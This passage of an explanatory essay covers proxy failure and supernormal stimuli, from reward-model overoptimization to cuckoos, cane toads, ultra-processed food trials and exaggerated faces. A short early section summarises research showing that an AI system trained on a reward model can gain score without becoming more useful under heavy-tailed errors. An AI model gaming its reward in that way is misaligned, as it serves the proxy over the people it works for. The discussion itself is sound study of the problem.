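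The outcome changes when some errors are enormous. Suppose instead that the score is exact for 999 candidates in 1,000, and that for the remaining one it includes a huge random error that varies greatly in size. True values still have a standard deviation of 1. Someone scores a batch of candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

| Candidates in the batch | Winner's average true value, normal errors | Winner's average true value, rare huge errors |
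|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | about 0 |

When huge errors are possible but rare, a small batch probably contains none, and picking the highest score works well. A large batch almost certainly contains several, so the winner is the candidate with the biggest error, and its true value is no better than that of a candidate chosen at random. Harder selection eventually gives no benefit, but it does no harm either, because the winner's true value falls only to the average. For it to reach −15, the proxy must reward something that is actually bad.

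The right-hand column roughly illustrates a heavy tail, in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked out how heavy-tailed errors affect an AI system trained on a reward model. Developers usually penalise such a system for moving away from the starting model's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, which is small when two models give nearly the same probability to every answer. The penalty is meant to keep the system close enough to a sensible starting point that it can't go far wrong.

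Kwa and his co-authors proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful. This is possible because KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the rarity of the answers the system shifts toward. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t². A system that behaves as before 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives answers with errors above a million, raises its average score by at least 1,000 with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. With normal errors (standard deviation 1), moving the same 0.1% to answers with errors above 10 raises the average score by about 0.01 and produces more than twice as much divergence. Extreme errors are so rare under a normal distribution that producing them adds too much divergence for the small gain in score.

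If errors are light-tailed, true usefulness keeps rising with the score as the penalty is relaxed. Kwa and his co-authors also measured the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails. But this result assumes that errors are independent of true value. A reward model that gives its highest scores to long, empty answers violates that assumption however light its tails are, so the result doesn't rule out the overoptimization that researchers have measured in training.

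### Is it all one mechanism?

John and colleagues argue that proxies fail in governments, brains and bird populations for the same reason, and call this *proxy failure*. In their terms, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. For example, in Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government wanted fewer rats, so it paid for dead ones, and later for tails alone. Rats without tails soon appeared in the streets, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

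John and colleagues require only two conditions, neither of which requires the regulator to be a person or the agents to intend anything. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, so that whatever produces more of it spreads, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. Those ways are often easier, so agents that search, or merely vary at random, will eventually find them. The regulator can't avoid the problem by dropping proxies, because it often can't observe its goal directly, can't foresee every consequence, and still has to rank its options.

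John and colleagues give examples from work, addiction and animal mating. A company paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. In their account of addiction, the brain uses dopamine as a rough measure of value, drugs raise dopamine directly, and the habits that lead to drug use grow stronger at the expense of others. In many bird and fish species, females choose redder males, and redness is thought to reflect health because it comes from carotenoid pigments. Some male fish make a different red pigment that may take fewer resources to make, and some male birds have feathers whose fine structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment.

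Staddon, Spence and the network modellers explain why a goose would prefer a giant egg but not where the egg would come from. The soccer ball reached the nest by accident. If eggs could compete for a goose's attention, as males compete for females, selection would produce the giant egg. John and colleagues add an account of that competition, in which every response to a proxy creates pressure to supply more of it. They don't predict how the regulator will respond to an amount of the proxy outside the range it has been exposed to. Predicting that still requires a gradient.

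A failed proxy isn't always a failure for the person using it. Aspartame, for example, is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, and its sweetness no longer tracks calories. John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation* rather than proxy failure, because people choose aspartame to get sweetness without the calories. In proxy appropriation, a failure at one level (the taste receptor) serves a goal at a higher one (the person's diet).

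The evidence so far does not establish a single mechanism. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems have more proxy failure. They also say that existing mathematical models are specific to their fields and that it is unclear what a unified one would look like. For now, the fields share only a description, which can still help researchers spot a problem in one field that another has already studied.

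In one of the twenty commentaries published with the article, the biologist Peter Nonacs denies that two of the biological examples are failures. The first is runaway sexual selection, in which peahens prefer long tails and the tails grow until they endanger the males. Nonacs argues that a peahen's evolutionary goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens, not healthier sons. A healthy son with a small tail may attract no mates, while a son with a large tail will attract many, so the tail is an accurate guide to how many grandchildren she will have.

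Nonacs also disputes an example in which newborn marsupials compete for teats. In one observation, 18 newborn opossums reached a pouch with 13 teats. John and colleagues argue that strong forearms help a newborn win this race even if the rest of its body suffers, so speed becomes a poor guide to quality. Nonacs replies that a newborn gains nothing from winning a teat if it dies before it can breed. Selection should therefore favor the best balance between the forearms and the rest of the body, which is also what the mother needs.

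The argument about peahens seems right, at least if the criterion is reproductive success. By that measure, the large tail still brings more of what selection favours, so the two have not decoupled. The argument about marsupials is less convincing because it leaves out the siblings. A newborn without a teat dies, so it may benefit from securing one even if that means having a weaker body. But the mother is worse off if it displaces a healthier sibling.

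In their reply, John and colleagues accept Nonacs's view of the peahen and deny that there is one correct goal. They ask the reader to imagine a second island where a predator catches peacocks with large tails. The birds there would waste less on display and have greater average fitness, so the tail looks like a failure if the goal is the success of the population. They concede that biologists dispute whether the good of a population is a goal at all. The philosopher Tuomas Pernu similarly argues in his commentary that a drug can ruin a person's life and still count as a success for the dopamine system, which is working as it should.

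This reply saves the examples but somewhat weakens the theory, because almost any proxy can count as a failure or a success if we can choose the goal after seeing the outcome. Anyone using the idea to make predictions has to name the criterion beforehand and stick to it, which is easier with an experiment or a training score than with a peahen's choice of mate.

Nonacs suggests warning colours as a better example. Many dangerous animals are brightly coloured, and harmless species copy them. Bright colours may then be a poor guide to danger, yet predators still avoid animals that have them because attacking a dangerous one could be fatal. A response can be worth keeping even when it is often mistaken, if the opposite mistake is much worse.

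### When the theory predicts no decoupling

Exaggerating a cue leads to decoupling only if value stops rising with the cue. In the worked example, decoupling came from the 0.05 in front of s². If that number were 0.005, value would peak at s = 100, and an object at s = 30 would be worth 25.5, far more than any natural object.

The response may also decline on its own. If the pigeon-style example includes a second unrewarded stimulus at +1, as strong as the one at −1, their effects oppose each other and the peak returns to 0. In Staddon's terms, this is an environment where oversized false eggs are common enough to be harmful. Varied training with counterexamples on both sides should do the same for a network, but only along the dimensions the counterexamples cover.

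Some cues are hard to raise without also raising the criterion. Biologists call these index signals. An example would be a call so deep that only a large animal could produce it. John and colleagues accept that such a direct causal link can prevent the proxy and the criterion from diverging. They also note that a proxy can inflate and remain informative. If every candidate's score rises by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

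Selecting less strongly on the proxy also helps. In the table of winners, picking the best of 100 worked well even with huge errors, and only much harder selection went wrong. Economists have similarly concluded that the easier a performance measure is to distort, the less a worker's wage should depend on it. John and colleagues use this to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

Finally, selection can act on whoever follows the proxy. A firm that rewards its sales staff for the number of calls they make, and gets many short, useless calls, will lose money until its managers change the rule or it goes bankrupt. Females misled by red pigment that is easy to produce should likewise leave fewer descendants than females that can tell the difference, if any such females exist. This correction prevents a lasting gap between the proxy and what it was selected to track only if it works faster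 than exaggerated cues spread. A firm can change a bonus scheme in a month, but a bird population needs a suitable mutation and many generations.

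## Exaggerated cues in the wild, and how fast animals adapt

A gull chick that pecks at a painted rod in a laboratory wastes a little energy. Wild animals sometimes lose much more by responding to the wrong object, as when a small bird raises a cuckoo instead of its own young, or a snake swallows a poisonous toad. Such cases can show whether exaggerated cues do real harm, and whether natural selection corrects the response.

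### What a cuckoo chick's calls achieve

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, such as the reed warbler. According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999), the chick throws out the other eggs and chicks a few hours after it hatches. The warblers then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves.

Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested the obvious candidate for a supernormal stimulus, the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth, in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*. They reddened the mouths of the hosts' own nestlings, and robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these nestlings no more food than others in the same nest.

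A cuckoo chick's begging call matters more than its size in getting hosts to feed it. *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls* (Davies, Kilner and Noble, 1998) tested this by placing single blackbird or song thrush chicks, which weighed as much as a cuckoo, in reed warbler nests. The warblers fed them less than they would a cuckoo. When a loudspeaker beside the chick played cuckoo calls, the warblers fed it as much as a cuckoo. A recording of a whole warbler brood worked equally well, and the cuckoo's rapid call matches a brood's calling rate.

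Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, explained why the cuckoo needs such a call. Reed warblers decide how much food to bring from both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo has only one mouth to show, so it makes up for the missing ones by calling. The call may therefore be exaggerated, but the warblers' response to the whole display isn't, because the cuckoo gets the same amount of care as a warbler brood. Kilner told Hari Sridhar in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (2017) that cuckoos "just tap into the existing rules".

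A cuckoo chick gets far more food than one warbler chick would, but no more than a brood would, so whether it is a supernormal stimulus depends on the comparison. The warblers could bring more food, at least for a while, since they work harder when researchers add chicks to the nest. Davies suggests that a cuckoo may gain nothing by pushing its hosts to a rate they can't sustain. Single cuckoos also don't grow unusually fast. In *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, they grew at about the same rate as a brood of four reed warblers, and more slowly than a blackbird chick of similar size.

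Most of the harm to the host warblers happens when the cuckoo chick throws out their brood, before its begging matters. Ignoring the calls afterwards wouldn't bring the brood back. Responding to them takes weeks of work and may deprive the warblers of the chance to nest again.

### Swallows that don't respond

If a cuckoo chick's begging call works on any small bird, it should work on the barn swallow, which cuckoos rarely parasitise. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, tested this in north-eastern China. They fixed a speaker close to each nest and counted the parents' feeding visits for an hour at a time. They compared silence, the calls of swallow chicks, and the calls of cuckoos raised by Oriental reed warblers, using about 90 nests for each. At 45 nests they also played the calls of a cuckoo raised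 by swallows.

The researchers expected the cuckoo calls to increase feeding. Instead, males fed their chicks less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females did so only during the calls of cuckoos from reed warbler nests.

Flaws in the design make the decrease hard to interpret. The silent hour always came first, so the swallows may have grown tired or wary by the time they heard the cuckoos. That wouldn't explain why they fed less during cuckoo calls than during swallow calls, because the researchers played those in random order. But the cuckoo recordings were 3.5 to 6.3 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, which might explain the difference. The fourth condition relied on a single cuckoo, recorded on a phone. The finding that cuckoo calls didn't increase feeding is therefore more convincing than the finding that they reduced it. But even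 the swallow calls didn't consistently increase feeding over silence, so the speaker may have been a poor substitute for a hungry chick.

The swallows probably hadn't evolved resistance to the call, at least not locally. An earlier survey of the reserve found no cuckoos in 349 swallow nests, but 62 in 373 Oriental reed warbler nests. A simpler explanation is that the call suits the rules by which the cuckoo's usual hosts feed their chicks, but not the rules swallows use. However, Tian and colleagues also cite an experiment in which cuckoo calls did increase feeding by red-winged blackbirds, an American species that cuckoos don't parasitise. It seems that researchers need to test a cue on each unfamiliar species to find out whether it works.

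### Beetles, bottles and roads

The best-known field case involves an Australian jewel beetle. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) saw males trying to copulate with short beer bottles, and suggested that the colour of the glass and the reflections from its small bumps attracted them. National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences* explains that females are larger than males and can't fly, so a flying male has some reason to look for a big, shiny object on the ground.

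KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) recounts a field test in which researchers set out four bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two had attracted beetles. Six males in total mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed them. Another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

This shows a strong response and some harm. It doesn't show that males prefer a bottle to a female, because the test offered no choice between them. Gwynne and Rentz also didn't estimate how many males died or how many females went unmated.

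Biologists call this an *evolutionary trap*, or an *ecological trap* when the animal is choosing where to live or breed. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, a study of egg-laying midges, sets out the conditions and cites a 2013 review by Robertson, Rehage and Sih on the many kinds of animals affected. The animal must choose by an indirect cue that used to predict survival and breeding, the environment must change quickly enough to break that link, and the animal must then pick an option that leaves it worse off than another available one. The beetle study doesn't show whether the last condition holds. A male that passes over a female for a bottle is in a trap, but a male with no female nearby may lose little by mounting a bottle if there are no ants.

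Aquatic insects are a clearer example because the artificial cue is stronger than the natural one and the harm is plain. Many of them find water by the polarized light it reflects (light that vibrates mainly in one direction), and some roads and buildings reflect polarized light more strongly than streams do. The insects lay their eggs on these surfaces, and the eggs die.

Even a deadly ecological trap may hardly affect a population if few animals encounter it. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled populations spread over many patches of habitat. Traps did the most damage when they were common, very attractive and very harmful to the animals that chose them.

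### When correcting the mistake costs too much

Many hosts throw out unfamiliar eggs, which can save them from raising a cuckoo. But a cuckoo egg can look much like the host's own, so a bird that tries to remove it may remove one of its own instead. Davies estimates how many of their own eggs reed warblers keep, out of an average of four.

| Host's behaviour | Nest without a cuckoo egg | Nest with a cuckoo egg |
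|---|---|---|
| Accepts every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Rejects the egg that looks wrong | 3.6 | 1.75 |

A warbler that rejects an egg picks the wrong one 30% of the time. If cuckoos lay in a fraction *p* of nests, accepting is worth 4(1 − *p*) and rejecting is worth 3.6(1 − *p*) + 1.75*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.19. Across Britain *p* is around 0.06, so a warbler does better by accepting eggs that resemble its own, even though it will sometimes raise a cuckoo.

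A similar argument may explain why reed warblers accept cuckoo chicks. If parents learned what their young look like from their first brood, a pair that got a cuckoo first would reject its own chicks from then on. But this argument can't hold for every host, because Kilner and a colleague later found that some Australian birds do reject cuckoo chicks. Kilner told Sridhar that she still didn't know exactly why reed warblers don't.

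Other hosts do seem to be behind in evolving defences. Cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, have spread across North America in the last two hundred years as people cleared the forests. The grassland and scrub birds they have long parasitised reject cowbird eggs more than the forest birds they reached recently do, even after researchers allow for how much a cowbird harms each host.

Behaviour can also change without evolution. At Wicken Fen in England, cuckoos laid in 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 but only 2–6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected odd-looking model eggs fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this drop too fast for genetic change and thinks individual birds were adjusting to the number of cuckoos around.

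### A tail that looks like a worm

Evolution can remove a harmful response while keeping a useful one. *Deception and the origin of honest signals* (Stuart-Fox, 2005) discusses a possible example from Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez's study of goodeids, a group of Mexican freshwater fish. Males of some species have a yellow band at the end of the tail that looks like a wriggling insect larva when the tail moves.

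Researchers tested six species of fish, three with a conspicuous tail band and three with a faint one or none. Females of all six spent more time near males with a conspicuous band, even when the researchers had painted it on with nail varnish. In the three species without a conspicuous band, both sexes also bit at it. When fish of one of these species were offered a banded tail and a real damselfly larva as long as the band, they attacked the tail first. The band was a supernormal stimulus in the strict sense for these fish, because they preferred it to food.

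In the species with conspicuous bands, the fish bit at them much less or not at all, but females were still attracted to banded males. Selection seems to have separated the feeding response from the courtship response. If females had become less responsive to anything yellow and wriggling, they might have missed real larvae.

The band also has drawbacks for its owner. In one species, males had lost an average of 5.1 square millimetres of tissue from the band, about a ninth of its area, while females had lost 1.6 from the same part of the tail. Males that regrew more of a clipped fin lost more weight. The band began as an imitation of food but may now indicate a male's condition to females, although the researchers didn't measure whether females benefit from choosing such males.

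This evidence compares living species instead of following one over time, so it doesn't show how fast the change happened. The separation is also incomplete. Fish of one species ignored the bands of their own males but bit at the brighter bands of two other species, so part of the change may be a higher threshold for biting, which a stronger cue could still exceed. Not every such signal follows this route. *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses* (Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which the signal became reliable while the original response stayed the same.

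### Black snakes and cane toads

The cane toad gives a better idea of how fast animals adapt. People brought it to Australia in 1935 to control pests of sugar cane. Australia had no native toads, and a toad presumably looks like a frog to a snake that eats frogs. The cue isn't exaggerated, but snakes that respond to it by eating a toad often die. As Staddon's account implies, selection couldn't have prepared the snakes for an animal they had never met.

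In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) compared red-bellied black snakes from places with and without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its main poison glands removed. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the 12 from toad-free places also ate the toad, but none of the 12 from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years did. Snakes have a generation time of about three years, so this difference took roughly 13 to 20 generations to develop.

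The exposed snakes also tolerated the poison better. After a measured dose, their swimming slowed less than that of snakes from toad-free places, and resistance was higher where toads had been present longer.

Phillips and Shine then tested whether snakes could acquire these traits during their lives. They fed 16 snakes a mouse or lizard laced with toad poison, at a dose that cuts a snake's speed by more than half for over a day. The snakes went on eating that kind of prey as before. Four smaller doses over a month didn't build resistance either. In the final test, the treated snakes slowed by 42% and the untreated ones by 24%. Acquired resistance would have produced the opposite pattern, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

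The refusal to eat toads is weaker evidence of inherited change than it looks. If toads kill the snakes that eat them in every generation, a researcher who collects survivors will find only snakes that refuse toads, even if their offspring are as willing to eat toads as ever. Phillips and Shine acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, partly because garter snakes largely inherit their food preferences. The steady rise in resistance is harder to explain without inheritance. In *Adapting to an invasive species* (2004), they also reported a change in body shape. Snakes in areas with toads had smaller heads for their size, and so couldn't swallow the largest and most poisonous toads.

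The adaptation seems to have come after a population collapse. Phillips and Shine cite several reports of massive declines in black snakes after toads arrived, though they call the reports anecdotal. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* describes dramatic declines in several other predators at the edge of the toads' range. One of them, the lace monitor, a large lizard, reportedly becomes scarcer when toads arrive but is common at some sites where toads have lived for decades. *Evolution caused by cane toads*, on the research site Cane Toads in Oz, states that toads haven't driven any species to extinction.

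### What decides the outcome

When a response does animals serious harm, selection against it is strong, but that selection works by killing animals or preventing them from breeding. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* explains that the worse a population fits its new conditions, the faster it shrinks at first. The black snakes survived long enough to adapt, but a smaller or more uniform population might not have. When a response does little harm, the population is safe, but selection against the response is weak.

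Selection also needs inherited differences. Half the black snakes from toad-free places already refused toads. Phillips (2004) found that keelbacks, another Australian snake, inherit much of their variation in resistance to toad poison, and that more resistant snakes are not measurably slower. The differences also have to affect who survives. In *Predator behaviour and morphology mediates the impact of an invasive species*, a study of toads and death adders, Phillips, Greenlees and colleagues argue that adaptation can be fast when an individual's traits strongly predict how much harm it suffers. If deaths are mostly due to luck, the survivors have no special advantage to pass on.

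The time animals have to adapt depends on how fast the environment changes compared with how fast they breed or learn. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that selection often can't keep up with changes that people cause. Learning is faster, but an animal can't learn from a choice it makes only once in its life, or from one that kills it, as when a snake dies from eating its first toad. *Trapped by habitat choice*, which reports an evolution experiment, argues that a trap is more stable when animals inherit a fixed preference than when they acquire it from the habitat they grew up in. When the preference is acquired, a few animals end up in the better habitat by accident, and their more numerous offspring prefer it.

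The source of the cue may also change. A beer bottle doesn't evolve, so a beetle that learned or evolved to ignore it would have solved the problem until the manufacturer changed the design. Cane toads are evolving in a way that helps the snakes, since they are smaller and less poisonous in areas they colonised longer ago. But when cuckoos' hosts began rejecting unfamiliar eggs, selection favoured cuckoos whose eggs looked more like the hosts' own, which made rejecting eggs riskier for the hosts.

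## Laboratory tests on people: food, faces and brain responses

Researchers can test people much as they test hatchlings with painted cardboard models, although they can't control people's earlier experience by raising them in an incubator. To establish a supernormal stimulus, they would vary a cue in steps, from ordinary to exaggerated, and find that people respond more strongly to the exaggerated version than to any natural example. To show decoupling as well, they would have to measure harm to the person who responds.

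Food is the most familiar candidate for a supernormal stimulus in people. Sugar, salt and fat were worth seeking when they were scarce, and manufacturers can now supply them in almost any amount. On the supernormal-stimulus account, people eat too much manufactured food because it tastes better than any natural food.

### Four weeks on a hospital ward

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) describes the first randomized trial of ultra-processed food. Such foods, which include chicken nuggets and packaged bread, are industrial formulations with additives and little whole food. Twenty adults lived on a ward of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. Staff offered them twice the calories they needed, told them to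 eat as much or as little as they wanted, and weighed the leftovers. The meals offered on the two diets contained similar amounts of carbohydrate, fat, sugar, salt and fibre.

People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on it and lost 0.9 on the other diet. The difference in calories shrank somewhat with time but was still 459 a day in the second week of each diet.

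This is good evidence of harm, at least over a fortnight, but much weaker evidence of exaggerated taste. Participants' pleasantness ratings for the two diets differed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Hunger, fullness and satisfaction hardly differed either. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* concludes that the trial did not confirm the idea that people overeat these foods because of an unnaturally high sensory appeal.

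Pleasantness ratings might not measure all of a food's appeal. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* describes two reward systems in the brain, one that makes a person seek something out and one that makes consuming it enjoyable. Hall's participants gave their ratings after one bite, which mostly measures enjoyment. They could have felt a stronger urge to keep eating the nuggets without finding them more pleasant, though their appetite ratings didn't show this.

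The result also depends on how the response is measured. Brunstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, reanalyzed Hall's data to see which parts of each meal people chose. According to HealthDay's *People on Unprocessed Diet Eat More Food But Fewer Calories* (2026), they found that the unprocessed meals were 57% larger by weight because people filled up on fruit and vegetables. A biologist who counted mouthfuls, as Tinbergen counted pecks, might have concluded that the unprocessed food drew the stronger response.

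### Trials since 2019

A Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues (2024) found an even larger difference, 813.5 calories a day. But Louie (2026) points out in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* that the trial had only nine participants, all overweight or obese men, and that each diet lasted a week. The men also ate about 15 grams less fibre a day on the ultra-processed diet, and less of the kind that takes chewing, which may be why they ate more.

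Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, gave 55 adults in England two diets for eight weeks each. Both diets followed the national guidelines on healthy eating, and participants could eat as much as they liked. They lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The difference is in the same direction as Hall's result, but an ultra-processed diet on which people lose weight is a poor example of a cue that leads them to overeat.

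In the English trial, 18% withdrew during the minimally processed diet and nobody withdrew during the ultra-processed diet, although all the meals were free and delivered. This may be the closest any of these trials came to measuring which food people would choose. Reviewers disagree about the other health effects. Louie reports that LDL cholesterol was better on the ultra-processed diet, while *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that it was better on the minimally processed diet.

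In a Danish trial of 43 young men, participants gained weight on ultra-processed food whether the researchers gave them adequate or excess calories. Something other than overeating may have contributed, but the diets differed in more than processing. The ultra-processed diet had about a quarter of the other diet's fibre, and 51 grams of added sugar per 1,000 calories compared with 2.5. Louie thinks poor nutrition is a likelier cause than processing.

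The trial with the most closely matched diets found the smallest effect. *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) describes a trial in which 27 people aged 18 to 25 ate fixed amounts of each diet for two weeks and then helped themselves from a buffet. The diets matched on 22 characteristics, according to SciTechDaily's *Ultra-Processed Foods May Be Rewiring Young Americans To Overeat*. Participants overall didn't eat more at the buffet after the ultra-processed diet. Those aged 18 to 21 did, but they were only about half of an already small group. The buffet also tested whether the diet had changed people's appetite afterwards, not whether the food itself is hard to stop eating.

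In each of the trials that let people eat freely, participants took in more calories, or lost less weight, on ultra-processed food. The size of the effect differed widely between trials, and none of them varied taste by itself.

### Softness, density and price

The diets on Hall's ward differed in ways that have little to do with flavour. The staff dissolved fibre supplements in the ultra-processed drinks to match the fibre in the two diets. With those drinks included, both diets had the same energy density, or calories per gram. Without them, the ultra-processed food had 1.96 calories per gram and the unprocessed food 1.06. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 7 grams a minute, perhaps because softer food takes less chewing, so they may have swallowed more before they felt full.

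Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) tested eating speed separately in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*. They gave 41 people two diets, both almost entirely ultra-processed. One used food textures that people eat quickly, and the other used textures that they eat slowly. The participants liked the diets equally, and the food had the same energy density, but they ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet. The difference lasted the full two weeks, though no one's weight changed measurably. The slow diet contained less fat (22% of calories against 33%), but the researchers found that this didn't account for the result. So texture alone can produce a difference more than two-thirds as large as the one on Hall's ward, with taste and processing held about constant.

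Hall then began a second trial at the NIH to separate the effects of energy density from those of hyperpalatable foods, which are high in fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt. He described the results from the first half of the participants to Bonnie Liebman of *Nutrition Action*.

| Diet | Energy density | Hyperpalatable foods | Calories eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | Low | Few | Baseline |
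| Ultra-processed | High | Many | About 1,000 a day more |
| Ultra-processed | High | Few | More, but perhaps by less |
| Ultra-processed | Low | Few | No overeating |

The last row counts against the idea that processing itself makes people overeat, since those meals still contained plenty of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. The third row suggests that energy density accounts for much of the overeating. But the trial had no diet with low energy density and many hyperpalatable foods, so it can't show whether rich flavour alone makes people overeat. The figures are also preliminary. Fortune (2025) reports that the 1,000-calorie figure is based on 18 participants, and DecenTrialz's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, a copy of the registry entry, now lists the trial as completed.

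Even that missing diet might not settle the question, because "hyperpalatable" describes a food's ingredients. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* explains that some researchers measure palatability by asking people how much they like a food, while others calculate it from the food's fat, sugar or salt content. Asking people is slow, so it is hard to say whether ultra-processed foods in general are more palatable. Calculation can classify thousands of products, but it assumes that these ingredients make food more palatable, which a test for supernormal taste would have to show.

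Protein may also play a part. If people keep eating until they have had a certain amount of protein, they will eat more of a diet that contains less of it. Hall and his colleagues calculated that this could explain at most half of the 508 calories. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 people ate about 196 fewer calories a day when equally tasty ultra-processed meals had 30% protein instead of 13%. Even on the higher-protein meals, they took in 18% more energy than they used.

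In *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, Dolan (2026) reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal matched on a dozen nutritional measures. If the result holds up, processing has some effect on the body that doesn't depend on how much people eat, but a larger rise in insulin doesn't show that people prefer the ultra-processed meal.

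Price can't explain the result on Hall's ward, where the food was free, but it could explain a good deal elsewhere. The ingredients for 2,000 calories a day of the ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, against $151 for the unprocessed ones. Someone who buys ultra-processed food because it is cheaper, and eats it quickly because it is soft, can gain weight without responding to any exaggerated cue.

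An exaggerated cue, such as a redder bill or a bigger egg, makes an animal respond more strongly, whereas soft, dense food seems to weaken the signals that make a person stop eating. This can still be a case of decoupling, because a full stomach and a tired jaw used to be fair proxies for having eaten enough calories and are worse ones when each mouthful contains twice as many. Similarly, the bacterium that swims the wrong way in the southern hemisphere is misled by a proxy that stays within its natural range.

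However, people don't lose track of calories completely. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* examines how much people ate at each meal on Hall's ward, across the full range of energy densities, which comes closer to a graded test than comparing two diets does. Calories per meal rose with energy density only up to about 1.4 calories per gram. Beyond that, people ate smaller portions. Calories per meal therefore don't keep rising with density, as they would need to under the theory of supernormal stimuli, although they may level off too late to prevent weight gain.

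### Fat with sugar, and sweetness against cocaine

DiFeliceantonio and colleagues (2018), in *Supra-Additive Effects of Combining Fat and Carbohydrate on Food Reward*, measured how much people wanted a food separately from how much they liked it. Participants in a brain scanner looked at pictures of familiar snacks and bid money for the snacks. Some snacks got their calories mainly from fat, some mainly from carbohydrate, and some from both. The researchers compared snacks that were equally familiar, equally liked and equal in calories.

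People bid more for a snack that split its calories between fat and carbohydrate than for a mainly fatty snack or a mainly carbohydrate one. If a calorie of fat and a calorie of carbohydrate each had a fixed worth, bids for the mixed snack should have fallen between bids for the other two. The mixed snack also produced more activity in brain regions that help assign value, including the dorsal striatum.

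The result would be evidence that the mixture of fat and sugar is a supernormal stimulus if the mixture were unnatural. *Position statement on nutrition therapy for overweight and obesity* asserts that natural unprocessed foods don't combine large amounts of sugar and fat. But human milk gets about half of its calories from fat and most of the rest from sugar, and every human ancestor drank it. The combination is rare in foods that adults could gather, but that doesn't show that it falls outside what the response evolved for. DiFeliceantonio and her colleagues compared kinds of snack and didn't raise the amount of fat or sugar in steps. They showed that people value the mixture more, but did not establish whether people value it more than the best natural food or are worse off for it.

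An experiment with rats is often cited to show how powerful sweetness is. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats press one lever for an injection of cocaine or another for 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats tried both levers each day before choosing, and 94% preferred the saccharin.

Lenoir and her colleagues checked the obvious objections. Rats preferred cocaine to plain water, so thirst didn't explain their preference for saccharin. They still chose saccharin when the researchers multiplied the cocaine dose by six, delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, or required more presses for either reward. Rats that had taken cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks also switched to saccharin.

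To explain this, they proposed that mammals evolved where sugar was scarce, and that modern diets give their sweet receptors a "supranormal" stimulation strong enough to override self-control. They called this speculation, and the experiment didn't test it, because it compared sweetness with a drug rather than with a milder, natural sweetness. The sweetness wasn't extreme either. The rats chose the water just as readily when it contained 4% sucrose, which the researchers treated as equal in strength to the saccharin, and an apple is about 10% sugar. So the rats preferred a sweetness within the range of ordinary fruit to cocaine. A test of supernormal sweetness would have to offer them something much sweeter than fruit and see whether they preferred it.

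### Faces

A face is easier to exaggerate in measured steps than a meal. Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994), in *Facial Shape and Judgements of Female Attractiveness*, had people rate photographs of 60 women. They averaged the shapes of all 60 faces, and separately averaged the 15 highest-rated. Viewers preferred the average of the 15. The researchers then increased every difference between the two averages, such as the difference in cheekbone height, by 50%. Viewers liked the exaggerated face even more, and the preferences of Japanese and white viewers went in the same direction.

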